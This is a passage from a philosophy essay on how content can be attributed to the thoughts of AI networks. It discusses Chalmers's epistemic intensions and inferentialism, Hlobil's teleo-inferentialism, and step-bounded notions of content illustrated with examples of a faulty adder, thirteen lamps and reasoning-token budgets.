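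If we do the same at every scenario, each whole sentence keeps its epistemic intension and only the intensions of its parts change. To change the intension of a whole thought, we can permute the scenarios instead. Consider four of them, which differ only in whether the lakes contain H2O or XYZ and in whether it is raining. The permutation exchanges the first two rows and leaves the others alone:

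| Scenario | "Water is XYZ" | "It is raining" | "Water is XYZ", permuted | "It is raining", permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O, rain | false | true | true | false |
| XYZ, dry | true | false | false | true |
| XYZ, rain | true | true | true | true |
| H2O, dry | false | false | false | false |

The permuted interpretation swaps the contents of the two thoughts. The network's thought "water is XYZ" is now true where it is raining, and its thought "it is raining" is true where the lakes contain XYZ. All the logical relations between them stay the same. For example, their conjunction is still true only in the third row. If we also permute the desires we attribute to the network, its choices will make as much sense as before.

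Lewis considered what to say when several interpretations tie for best. His more cautious option is to accept only what they agree on. The thought "water is XYZ" would then be true in the third row, false in the fourth and indeterminate in the first two. That would be a poor result for a question about water, because whether it had an answer would depend on the weather.

### Thought logs and ideal rationality

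The ambiguity matters for what Chalmers calls thought logging, a practical project of listing an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, objects that if interpretation leaves attitudes underdetermined, there may be no unique sequence of them to record. The log would then depend on choices the interpreter had already made.

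The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify strict constraints of ideal rationality or behaviour that would fix a single set of attitudes. But it concedes that even a constraint like ideal rationality may leave attributions underdetermined, and the permutations support this. A network that never made a logical mistake would fit both interpretations in the second table. Anna and Bea both reason flawlessly, so requiring flawless reasoning won't tell us which of them the network resembles. We would also be using ideal rationality to fix the attributions, when we wanted the attributions to help us say what the network's ideal verdicts are.

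The philosopher McCarthy is more optimistic. He finds that Davidson's and Lewis's constraints allow many incompatible descriptions of even a simple language, if they allow any at all, but argues that a fairly modest set of principles can resolve the indeterminacies that naturally arise. However, his claim concerns idealized agents or populations, not a network that fails to carry digits when adding.

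### Williams and the bubble

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robbie Williams tries to reduce the indeterminacy. As Chalmers describes the book, Williams adds three things to traditional interpretivism. The first is source intentionality, which is content that perception and action have before any interpretation begins. Williams follows Karen Neander in explaining it by biological function. The second is substantive rationality, which includes good induction, good explanation and morality. Williams uses it alongside structural rationality, which includes coherence and choosing means that suit one's ends. The third is a language of thought, a set of word-like symbols that recur in different mental states.

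Williams thinks he needs substantive rationality because of what he calls the Bubble Puzzle. Perception and action concern only what happens in a limited region around the agent. Even if the contents of perception and action are fixed, we could permute the contents of thoughts about everything outside this bubble.

Chalmers regards this as overkill, because a little more source intentionality would be enough. Suppose someone perceives things up to 100 metres away, and her concept of being one metre apart gets its content from perception. She can then think about an object 200 metres away by chaining 200 steps of one metre. The concept has the same content beyond 100 metres as within that range, so we can't reinterpret her thoughts about distant objects at will.

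He also doubts that induction and morality help to determine content. We can easily imagine an agent with no morals and, with slightly more effort, one that expects the future to differ from the past. It is much harder to imagine an agent that rejects simple deductions, such as inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". This seems right, and it helps with interpreting networks, since their contents would not depend on whether they shared our moral views.

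Chalmers also objects that once Williams assumes a language of thought, his view is very close to inferentialism, which holds that inferences determine content. Williams himself explains "and" by the inferences it figures in. Interpretivists look for the content that makes a whole subject most rational, while inferentialists usually look for the content that makes certain key inferences valid. Chalmers prefers validity partly because it doesn't require a separate account of rationality. That is an advantage here, because we lack an account of good reasoning for networks.

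### Two tiers

Chalmers's 2021 lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* divides concepts into two tiers. A relatively small first tier gets its content from something other than inferences to further concepts. The rest get theirs from their inferential connections to the first tier and to each other. Chalmers calls the basic concepts "anchors" in his slides, *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism*.

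Anchors eliminate the permuted interpretation of the four scenarios. Let D be a description of the scenario with H2O and rain, written in first-tier vocabulary whose content is already fixed. Suppose the network infers from D that water is not XYZ. On the permuted interpretation, "water is XYZ" is true at this scenario, so the inference leads from a truth to a falsehood. The ordinary interpretation makes the inference valid, so we should prefer it.

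The slides define an intension by the inferences a sentence "ideally should enter into, not those it does enter into". The defining inferential role is therefore normative and heavily idealized.

In the lecture, however, Chalmers proposes that a subject's actual dispositions to infer determine a concept's content, and that the content then determines which inferences the subject ought to make. He doesn't use this normative role to explain content, because which inferences we ought to make with a concept plausibly depends on what the concept means. The proposal is also narrower than the definition, since it applies only to subjects who have mastered a concept and aims to give a sufficient condition for having a given content, not a necessary one.

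Chalmers fixes a concept's intension using only a special class of inferences, "C-inferences" (for "constitutive", "compelling" or "conceptual"). A habit of inferring that a bachelor is untidy does not count, because untidiness is irrelevant to what "bachelor" means. He assigns the concept an intension that makes its C-inferences truth-preserving at every scenario. If several intensions do this, the content is indeterminate between them.

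Few inferences that ordinary people make are conclusive, so he also includes some that new information can defeat. His example is knowledge:

1. If a claim is false, nobody knows it.
2. If someone doesn't believe a claim, she doesn't know it.
3. If her belief is true and justified, she knows it, other things being equal.
4. If her belief rests on a falsehood, she doesn't know it.
5. If she is right by luck, she doesn't know it, other things being equal.

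Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, so rule 3 provisionally classifies it as knowledge. But it rests on the false assumption that the clock is working, so rule 4 conclusively overrides that classification. If no rule had been conclusive, the last provisional classification would have stood. A short list of ordinary dispositions can therefore classify many scenarios without a superhuman reasoner.

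### Finding the C-inferences in a network

The three-digit adder shows what this approach can achieve. Chalmers's answer to the quus problem is that addition can be defined from first-tier concepts, including that of a successor, the next whole number. If *s*(*n*) is the successor of *n*, two rules are enough:

*a* + 0 = *a*

*a* + *s*(*b*) = *s*(*a* + *b*)

If these are the network's C-inferences for "+", then "+" means addition. Applying the second rule 3,001 times and then the first gives 5,999 + 3,001 = 9,000, so 8,990 is a mistake, however often the network outputs it.

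We still have to show that these rules are the C-inferences and that dropping carries is not one. If the network is disposed both to follow the rules and to drop carries, no function makes all of its inferences truth-preserving. Chalmers allows C-inferences to come in degrees, so we could give the recursive rules more weight, but we would need a reason. The concept of a successor must also already have determinate content. Otherwise the sceptic can repeat the challenge for "successor" and ask why it doesn't mean something that changes at large numbers.

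The account would be circular if it picked out C-inferences by what the concepts mean. Chalmers considers three psychological markers. The first is that a C-inference is primitively compelling, meaning that the subject doesn't accept it on the basis of anything else. The second is that the subject will never give it up, and the third is that it has a distinctive feel. The third is useless for a network without experiences, and the second is doubtful for a model that changes its answers when a user objects.

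The first is more promising because an engineer could test it. Suppose she finds the components that store the fact that water is H2O, switches them off and repeats the XYZ question. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the original "no" probably depended on that stored belief. In that case it was not a C-inference, and we have some reason to think the network has Anna's concept. If the answer is still "no", it becomes more likely that the network has Bea's concept. Since duplicates have the same causal organization, this test would lead us to attribute the same concept to each of them.

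The test would be hard to carry out. Elhelo and colleagues found that models can store a single fact in several places, so a "no" might survive only because the engineer missed one of them. Switching off the components could also damage the concept along with the belief. Chalmers considers finding a non-circular way to identify C-inferences the most serious problem for his account, and he is far from confident that anyone will solve it.

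### A source for a text-only network

Even if we identified the C-inferences, a network trained only on text would need first-tier concepts. For people, Chalmers's candidates include concepts of logic, number, space, time, colour, consciousness and laws of nature, as well as "I" and "now". He suspects that some get their content from their structural roles in reasoning, as "and" does, and others from acquaintance, a direct awareness of things such as the redness of an experience. A text-only network has no perception of lakes or colours to draw on.

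A text-only network has a causal connection with tokens. On what Chalmers calls an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The network's states correlate most directly with pieces of text, so its bubble contains only words. By chaining, it could represent a token a million places back, far outside its context window, just as Chalmers's perceiver can think of something 200 metres away. But each step through a text leads only to more text. The running code determines which token each input number stands for, so duplicates share this connection. It would still support only thoughts about words, not thoughts about water.

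Chalmers contrasts information principles, which look at a state's causes, with use principles, which look at its effects. The two can conflict even for a simple feature. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model's outputs constantly mentioned that bridge. But other bridges can also activate the feature, so its causes suggest that it represents something broader than its effects suggest. Chalmers reports that theorists increasingly use both principles, because information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves much about what a state represents undetermined.

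A second possible source is structure. Chalmers thinks language models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language. He describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations so that a probe detected a white tile on e4 instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile there.

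This is good evidence that the network has a model of the board, but structure alone doesn't determine which square is which. If we rotate an Othello board by half a turn, d5 moves to e4, the starting position looks the same, and every legal game becomes another legal game. The pattern of legal play therefore fits equally well whether we interpret the network's state as being about e4 or about d5. People settle which square it is by using the label "e4" for one and not the other.

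Structure might determine more of the network's content if the network has the concept of a law of nature. It could then think of hydrogen and oxygen by their places in the laws of physics and chemistry, and of H2O as a compound of the two. Duplicates would also share this content. But we would still have to explain what makes the network's concept a concept of laws rather than of some other pattern with the same structure. If the explanation is only the concept's role in reasoning, we can permute "law" along with everything else.

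Acquaintance would solve the problem for any network that had experiences. If experience depends only on the computation, a network's duplicates have the same experiences. But Chalmers doubts that anyone can explain acquaintance in naturalistic terms, and nobody knows whether language models have any experiences.

The remaining source is the language in the training text. Chalmers mentions the view that language models inherit the meanings of the words they use. This view is the most natural explanation of how a text-only network could think about water. It makes content wide, because the networks trained on English and English* would inherit different meanings even though they have the same weights.

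Chalmers offers three ways to deal with this dependence on surroundings. An interpreter can include the relevant facts about the environment, attribute only narrow content, or replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". The last option is useful in practice, because an engineer who wants to predict a model's behaviour rarely needs to know what the liquid is made of. But "clear" and "liquid" also need a source, so the description doesn't supply a first tier.

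### Learning well and learning badly

Chalmers holds that actual dispositions determine content, and that content determines which inferences are correct. In *Teleo-Inferentialism*, Hlobil (2022) reverses this order of explanation, holding that biological function determines the norms of inference and that these norms determine content.

A heart that doesn't pump blood is malfunctioning, whatever anyone thinks about it. Hlobil argues that our capacities to reason have standards of the same general kind. Nobody is born able to reason about democracy or complex numbers, but people are born with a capacity to learn to do so, which they can exercise well or badly. The norms for a person's concept are those of the capacity she would have acquired from the same examples and teaching if she had learned without defect. If she would then have learned to add, "+" means addition in her thoughts, even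 if she actually learned imperfectly and regularly forgets to carry.

This also lets Hlobil answer the quus problem. A well-functioning human given ordinary lessons with small numbers will learn to add, and would need special lessons to learn to quadd. A Martian might be built so that the same ordinary lessons properly produce quadding. Hlobil says the human's and the Martian's capacities could be physically indistinguishable and still be subject to different standards, because what counts as learning well depends on the learner's nature.

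He leaves open where functions come from. On one view, a heart's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured hearts. On others, it is the heart's contribution to a goal of the organism, or to keeping the organism alive. On the first view, selection history helps to fix which inferences are correct. But a learner's own history matters on every view, because the norms depend on what she had the opportunity to learn.

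Hlobil accepts that the resulting content isn't narrow. He describes two people who have identical dispositions with identical physical bases. One has learned a concept perfectly and the other has learned a different concept badly, so their thoughts differ in content even though the two people are internally the same.

We can construct the same case for networks if we treat training as the counterpart of learning. One company trains a network on ordinary sums, but a bug in the training code prevents it from learning to carry with long numbers. A puzzle company correctly trains another network on a table of splus values. By coincidence, the two runs end with the same weights. When each network writes 8,990 for 5,999 + 3,001, the first has made a mistake about addition and the second is right about splus. Unlike most of the earlier proposals, this one gives a clear reason for the difference,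 since only the first network learned badly.

However, the reason depends on what training is for. If its function is to predict text, a perfectly trained network will reproduce common human errors, because predicting text well includes predicting those errors. If its function is to produce correct answers, the errors are defects. A training algorithm is not a product of natural selection in the ordinary sense, so its function presumably comes from the engineers who chose it, and two companies could run the same code for different purposes. The same general standards of good inference may apply to all duplicates of a network, but the duplicates could have been trained for different purposes and on different examples.

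A network whose weights someone typed in by chance would be a harder case still. It had no training, so there is nothing it would have learned if its training had gone well. Teleosemantic theories, which explain content by function, face the same objection from Davidson's Swampman, a perfect replica of a person that comes into existence by accident. Hlobil sets that objection aside.

These cases are far-fetched, and in practice copies of a network come from the same file and so share a training history. But content might vary among ordinary copies too. Hlobil imagines Abby, whose parent teaches her British spelling on a desert island. She learns badly and, by a fluke, spells exactly as Americans do. At first she is a poor British speller. Hlobil says that once she has lived in America long enough without being corrected, she has acquired the capacity to spell the American way, though she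 may not notice any change. If networks are like Abby, a copy of the faulty adder that serves satisfied puzzle designers for several years could come to mean splus without any change to its weights, while the bank's copy still meant addition.

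## Lowering the ideal: content for limited reasoners

The proposals so far are all attempts to define what a network would conclude if it reasoned without mistakes. We could lower this standard and define the content of the network's thoughts by what a limited reasoner could work out.

Even if we know how to apply the full ideal, it assigns the same content to thoughts that a network treats differently. On Chalmers's definition, the intension of any a priori truth is true at every scenario. Suppose a network accepts that 7 + 3 is 10 but rejects 389 × 47 = 18,283. Both equations are correct, so the two thoughts have the same intension, and the network has accepted and rejected the same content. Its false equations also share an intension, which is false at every scenario, however large or small the errors are.

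### Learning something from a proof

Chalmers wants epistemic intensions to serve much of the purpose that senses served for the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege used senses to explain differences in cognitive significance, such as why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be news to someone when "Hesperus is Hesperus" can't. Intensions can explain this difference because there are scenarios in which the evening star is not the morning star. But a true equation can also be news, and intensions can't explain why, because the equation is true in every scenario.

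In a footnote to *The Frontloading Argument*, Heck (2018) doubts that such an idealized theory can help us understand the thoughts of non-ideal agents such as human beings at all. Heck believes that Chalmers's view abstracts from deductive reasoning, and that no view that does so can describe human thought accurately. Heck doesn't develop the point there, but an example might support it. On Chalmers's view, someone who spends an hour deducing one theorem from another ends with a thought that has the same intension as the one she started with. The theory gives the same description of a network that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning to get from one equation to another.

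Jason Stanley argues in *Constructing Meanings* that the theory fails as an account of cognitive significance. Chalmers had anticipated the problem in *Constructing the World*, where his main answer is to add structure to contents. The content of "77 × 33" is then built from the intensions of its parts, so it differs from the content of "2541" even though both pick out the same number in every scenario.

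Stanley replies that structure can't distinguish two terms when both are simple. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger proved that two versions of quantum mechanics, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, are mathematically equivalent. Stanley suggests it is easy to imagine that the proof also equates a basic term of one with a basic term of the other. The two terms would then have the same intension and no parts to distinguish them, even though it took a famous proof to connect them.

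Chalmers doubts that there are such pairs. If we introduced the name "Num" for 77 × 33, he says, the name would arguably have a complex content despite looking simple. Stanley uses the name "Russell's Strategy" for positing hidden complexity in this way whenever an a priori identity is surprising. Bertrand Russell could justify the strategy because he held that we know the basic objects of thought completely, so an identity between two of them could never surprise us. Stanley argues that Chalmers can't borrow this justification, because Chalmers denies that we can define all our other concepts in terms of basic ones.

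With a network, we may have a better way to detect hidden complexity. Suppose it learns to use "kel of n" for the sum of the first n odd numbers and "dob of n" for the square of n. These are always equal (for 4, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 and 4 × 4 = 16), but the network may not have inferred this. If an engineer found that it computes kels by repeated addition and dobs by multiplication, she could attribute different structures to the two concepts without relying on anyone's surprise. All the network's duplicates would share those structures. But a network that had memorized both sets of values might have no such structure.

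Chalmers's other answer is to accept that intensions are a little coarser than Frege's senses. He thinks there are many kinds of content with different jobs, and intensions need not do all of them. Stanley finds this too cavalier, because a proof that A is B and an observation that A is B can be equally important discoveries. Anyone who explains cognitive significance with tools that are sensitive to mathematical equivalence is, he says, "using the wrong resources". (Chalmers (2014), in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense*, replied to Stanley and two other critics.)

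### What *n* steps can rule out

For mathematical discoveries to exclude scenarios as empirical discoveries do, we need more scenarios. Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, suggests getting them by adopting a stricter notion of epistemic necessity. For example, we might count a claim as necessary only if it is obvious a priori, or only if someone could prove it in *n* steps of logic. Under a stricter standard, fewer claims are necessary, so more scenarios are possible and we can use intensions to draw finer distinctions between thoughts.

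Allowing any a priori step, and not only steps of logic, we can define a step-bounded version:

- A thought T is *n*-necessary if there is an a priori derivation of T with at most *n* steps.
- T is *n*-possible if there is no a priori refutation of T with at most *n* steps.

Suppose a network accepts the false equation 389 × 47 = 18,293, and the only way to check it is to multiply in parts. Two steps give the partial products, and a third adds them to get 18,283, so the equation is 2-possible but not 3-possible. If we allow only two steps, the network's thought should be true at some scenarios, so it no longer has the same content as every other arithmetical falsehood.

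Fewer thoughts are *n*-possible as *n* grows. But even with no limit on *n*, we don't quite reach Chalmers's ideal if the steps all come from a fixed list of rules. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent list of this sort that covers basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Stanley explains that Chalmers deals with this by supposing a being with an infinite capacity for parallel reasoning, which can check a claim about all numbers by checking every number at once.

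A step bound also brings back the earlier problem of a theorem whose proof is too long. If a system can prove a lemma L and the conditional "if L, then S" within the bound, but can't prove S within it, there should be a scenario at which L and the conditional are true and S is false.

Chalmers allows that a non-ideal scenario might make two claims true without making their conjunction true. This would be absurd for an ideal reasoner, but it may be exactly right for a limited one, because people often know two things without putting them together. But we also want to exclude scenarios that any competent thinker would reject at once, and this is very hard to do.

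### Thirteen lamps

David Lewis wrote in a letter that he could reason about subtly impossible situations but rejected suppositions that led fairly quickly to blatant impossibilities, and that he didn't understand the distinction. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, quotes the letter and tries to make the distinction precise. He describes "moderately ideal" agents, who know everything they can infer from their knowledge by applying a rule of logic once. For them, a contradiction is blatant if one step is enough to expose it. Bjerring takes the general idea from Mark Jago, who points out that someone may fail to draw a conclusion because she lacks the resources, not because she is irrational.

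An example with thirteen lamps shows what goes wrong. Suppose someone accepts these fourteen claims:

- Lamp 1 is on.
- If lamp 1 is on, lamp 2 is on; if lamp 2 is on, lamp 3 is on; and so on, up to lamp 13 (twelve conditionals).
- Lamp 13 is off.

We can refute the claims by inferring that lamp 2 is on, then that lamp 3 is on, and so on until we contradict the last claim. This takes twelve inferences, and no route that combines two claims at a time is shorter. If reasoning is limited to eleven steps, the claims are jointly possible, so there should be a scenario at which they are all true.

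A scenario is maximally specific, so it specifies whether each lamp is on. Lamp 1 is on and lamp 13 is off, so somewhere in the row a lit lamp is followed by an unlit one. Suppose these are lamps 7 and 8. The scenario also contains "if lamp 7 is on, lamp 8 is on", and a single inference from this conditional yields a contradiction.

The same thing happens wherever the row changes from lit to unlit. If every scenario has to respect each one-step inference, no scenario can contain all fourteen claims, even though refuting them takes twelve steps. A longer row doesn't help. A thousand lamps would require 999 inferences, but every complete scenario would still contain a lit lamp next to an unlit one.

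Bjerring proves a general result of this kind for propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "if" and similar words. No space of scenarios can include some impossible ones, exclude every blatantly impossible one, and contain only complete scenarios. In the notes to his 2011 paper, Chalmers credits Bjerring with establishing the difficulty and calls it perhaps the biggest open problem in this area. Any combination of claims can count as a scenario unless there are constraints on how claims fit together, but if those constraints are strong enough to exclude obvious contradictions, the scenarios may describe only thinkers who have already drawn every logical conclusion.

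We could give up completeness. An incomplete scenario might contain the fourteen claims and leave lamps 2 to 12 unsettled, so that no single inference would produce a contradiction. We would then have to define truth at such a scenario. If a claim is true there whenever one inference leads to it, "lamp 2 is on" is true but "lamp 3 is on" is not. Chalmers notes that implication between non-ideal scenarios can fail to carry over from one step to the next in this way.

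A complete description also causes trouble for a limited reasoner. The description D of the XYZ-scenario may cover every particle in a universe. A reasoner limited to a thousand steps who starts from D will use them up long before she reaches the lakes, so almost every ordinary thought will be indeterminate. In an early draft, *The Nature of Epistemic Space (2001 version)*, Chalmers says that maximal statements may be too complex to have interesting connections with ordinary thoughts, and suggests using classes of statements instead. For a network, someone would have to decide which short statements about lakes and taps to put in the class.

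### Letting each inference take time

Bjerring's definition of a moderately ideal agent already depends on time. If the agent knew everything that followed in one step from what she knew, she would know that lamp 2 is on, therefore that lamp 3 is on, and so on to the end of the row. To prevent this, Bjerring describes her state over the brief time it takes to apply one rule. That state includes what she already knows and what a single application adds.

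Bjerring and Mattias Skipper later gave time a larger role in what they call a dynamic approach. The idea is to describe what an agent can infer from her beliefs as well as what she believes. We can write B*p* for "she believes *p*" and ⟨*n*⟩B*p* for "she can come to believe *p* in *n* steps of reasoning". A competent agent then satisfies this condition:

If B*p* and B(if *p*, then *q*), then ⟨1⟩B*q*.

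The condition doesn't imply that she already believes *q*. If she accepts that lamp 1 is on and accepts the twelve conditionals, she can come to believe that lamp 2 is on after one step and that lamp 13 is on after twelve. Each inference takes a step, so a chain of easy inferences no longer makes her omniscient. We can keep scenarios that contain blatant contradictions, because her competence now consists in how she moves from one state to the next.

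This seems the right way to describe a limited reasoner, but it changes our account of a thought's content. Each scenario now gets a series of verdicts, one for each number of steps, instead of a single verdict. Given the first thirteen claims about the lamps, the verdict on "lamp 13 is on" is indeterminate for up to eleven steps and true from the twelfth onwards.

The condition also describes someone who is slow but never wrong, whereas networks both run out of time and make mistakes. The adder that drops its carries writes 8,990 for 5,999 + 3,001. Two steps of ordinary column addition refute this, because the 1 carried from the units makes the tens digit 0, not 9. For the network's answer to be true at some scenario, the limit on column steps must be below two. But the same network may handle all thirteen lamps, which suggests a limit of at least twelve.

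No single number describes both abilities. We could use different limits for different subjects, or follow another of Chalmers's suggestions and exclude a whole kind of reasoning. He imagines, for example, a space of scenarios that leaves out moral reasoning, so that competing moral views remain possible. Similarly, we could exclude carrying with numbers of more than three digits. That would give the adder's wrong answer a non-empty content, but to choose this restriction we would already have to regard dropped carries as a gap in the network's reasoning about addition, and someone who thought the network meant splus would not regard them that way.

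### Counting steps in tokens

Reasoning tokens seem to be a natural measure of effort. We could ask the network a conditional question about a scenario, give it a budget of, say, 500 tokens, and count the question as open if the network can't settle it within the budget. Unlike ideal reflection, this is something a researcher could try. But the number of inferences that fit into a budget depends on how the network writes them.

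In the lamp example, a network might write a ten-token sentence for each inference and need 120 tokens in total. If the prompt encourages shorthand, the network might need only two tokens per inference, or 24 in total. With a budget of 50 tokens, it would finish in shorthand but not in full sentences. The weights and the fourteen claims are the same in both cases, so whether "lamp 13 is on" is settled depends on the style of the prompt.

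A prompt can also supply part of the proof. If the researcher adds "if lamp 1 is on, lamp 7 is on", which follows from the other conditionals, one inference replaces six and the refutation takes seven steps instead of twelve. With a limit of eight steps, adding this remark changes the story from possible to impossible, even though the story already implied it.

Some of the reasoning may take place within a forward pass, without using any reasoning tokens. A network performs many operations at the same time, so we have to decide whether to count inferences or rounds of inference. The lamp story takes only three rounds if a reasoner can combine several pairs of claims at once:

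| Round | Results | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp 2 is on; if 2, then 4; if 4, then 6; if 6, then 8; if 8, then 10; if 10, then 12; lamp 12 is off | 7 |
| 2 | Lamp 4 is on; if 4, then 8; if 8, then 12 | 3 |
| 3 | Lamp 8 is on; lamp 8 is off | 2 |

There are still twelve inferences, but they fit into three rounds. The story therefore remains possible under a limit of eleven inferences but is excluded under a limit of eleven rounds.

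The choice of rules can matter far more than this. Calculating 5,999 + 3,001 takes 3,002 applications of the rules in the earlier definition of addition by successors, but only four steps with column addition. With a limit of 100 steps, the correct sum is necessary if we use columns and merely possible if we use successors. We could even add the sum itself as a rule and make it necessary in one step. So a limit of *n* steps has no definite meaning until we specify a proof system.

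The rules might come from the network itself. We could count an inference as one step if the network reliably makes it in a single forward pass. Duplicates would then share rules, provided that we used the same prompts and the same standard of reliability. But the adder reliably drops carries, so dropping them would be one of its rules, and we would again be determining content from its actual dispositions, including its mistakes.

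Or we could keep only the network's sound inferences. This version depends on the truths of logic and arithmetic as well as the weights, but those truths are the same for every copy. It is probably the most attractive version of the proposal, because it describes what the network could establish using abilities it really has. It works for the lamps, where everyone agrees which inferences are sound. But we can't use it to decide whether dropping a carry is unsound, because that depends on whether "+" means addition or splus.

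Whoever runs the network usually sets the budget. A company might allow 200 reasoning tokens in a free phone app and 20,000 in a paid service that uses the same weights. If content depended on each copy's actual budget, the same thought could be open for the copy in the app and settled for the one in the paid service, so content wouldn't be narrow.

To keep the content narrow, we can assign every copy the whole series of contents, one for each budget. Two copies can share a series even if their owners use different budgets, as long as we also fix the prompt and the rules. This fits Chalmers's view of non-ideal content. He thinks there is probably no canonical version, only a spectrum from the ideal down to a notion on which anything is possible, and that different parts of it suit different purposes.

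### What content relative to a budget explains

A series of this kind does some things better than an epistemic intension. It can distinguish a false equation that the network could correct with 50 more tokens from one that would take 50,000, which is useful in deciding how long to let the network reason. It also gives a more unified account of discovery. If the limit is low enough, the basic terms of matrix mechanics and wave mechanics can pick out different things at some scenarios. Schrödinger's proof then excludes those scenarios, just as an astronomer's observations exclude others.

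But part of Stanley's objection becomes stronger. He suggests that if we had contents fine enough to explain cognitive significance, we could construct the coarser ones from them, and Chalmers's intensions would be superfluous. He also worries that we need the finer contents to construct scenarios at all. He borrows an example from Kripke, in which someone has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the Polish prime minister without realizing they are the same man. She can learn something from "Paderewski is Paderewski", so a scenario built from ordinary sentences would miss a distinction she makes. Chalmers can answer that he assigns apriority to particular thoughts, not public sentences. But then we have to know which thoughts she has before we can count the steps between them, and the same is true of a network.

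An epistemic intension was also supposed to give a thought's actual truth-value when evaluated at the thinker's own scenario. A step limit can prevent this. Suppose a true equation follows from the complete description of the network's world only after a million steps, and the limit is a thousand. If truth at a scenario requires a derivation within the limit, the equation is indeterminate there although it is true. We could restore the right value by including the equation among the scenario's claims, but only by putting the answer into the description.

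The pattern that Oscar and Twin Oscar share is easier to capture. Given the short description "the liquid in the lakes has always been XYZ", each can conclude in one step that water is XYZ, so a small budget is enough to reveal it. Anna, who has the ordinary concept, also reaches this conclusion in one step. Bea, whose concept applies only to H2O, concludes in one step that water is *not* XYZ. Any budget of at least one step allows both inferences, so we can't find out whose concept the network has by changing the budget.
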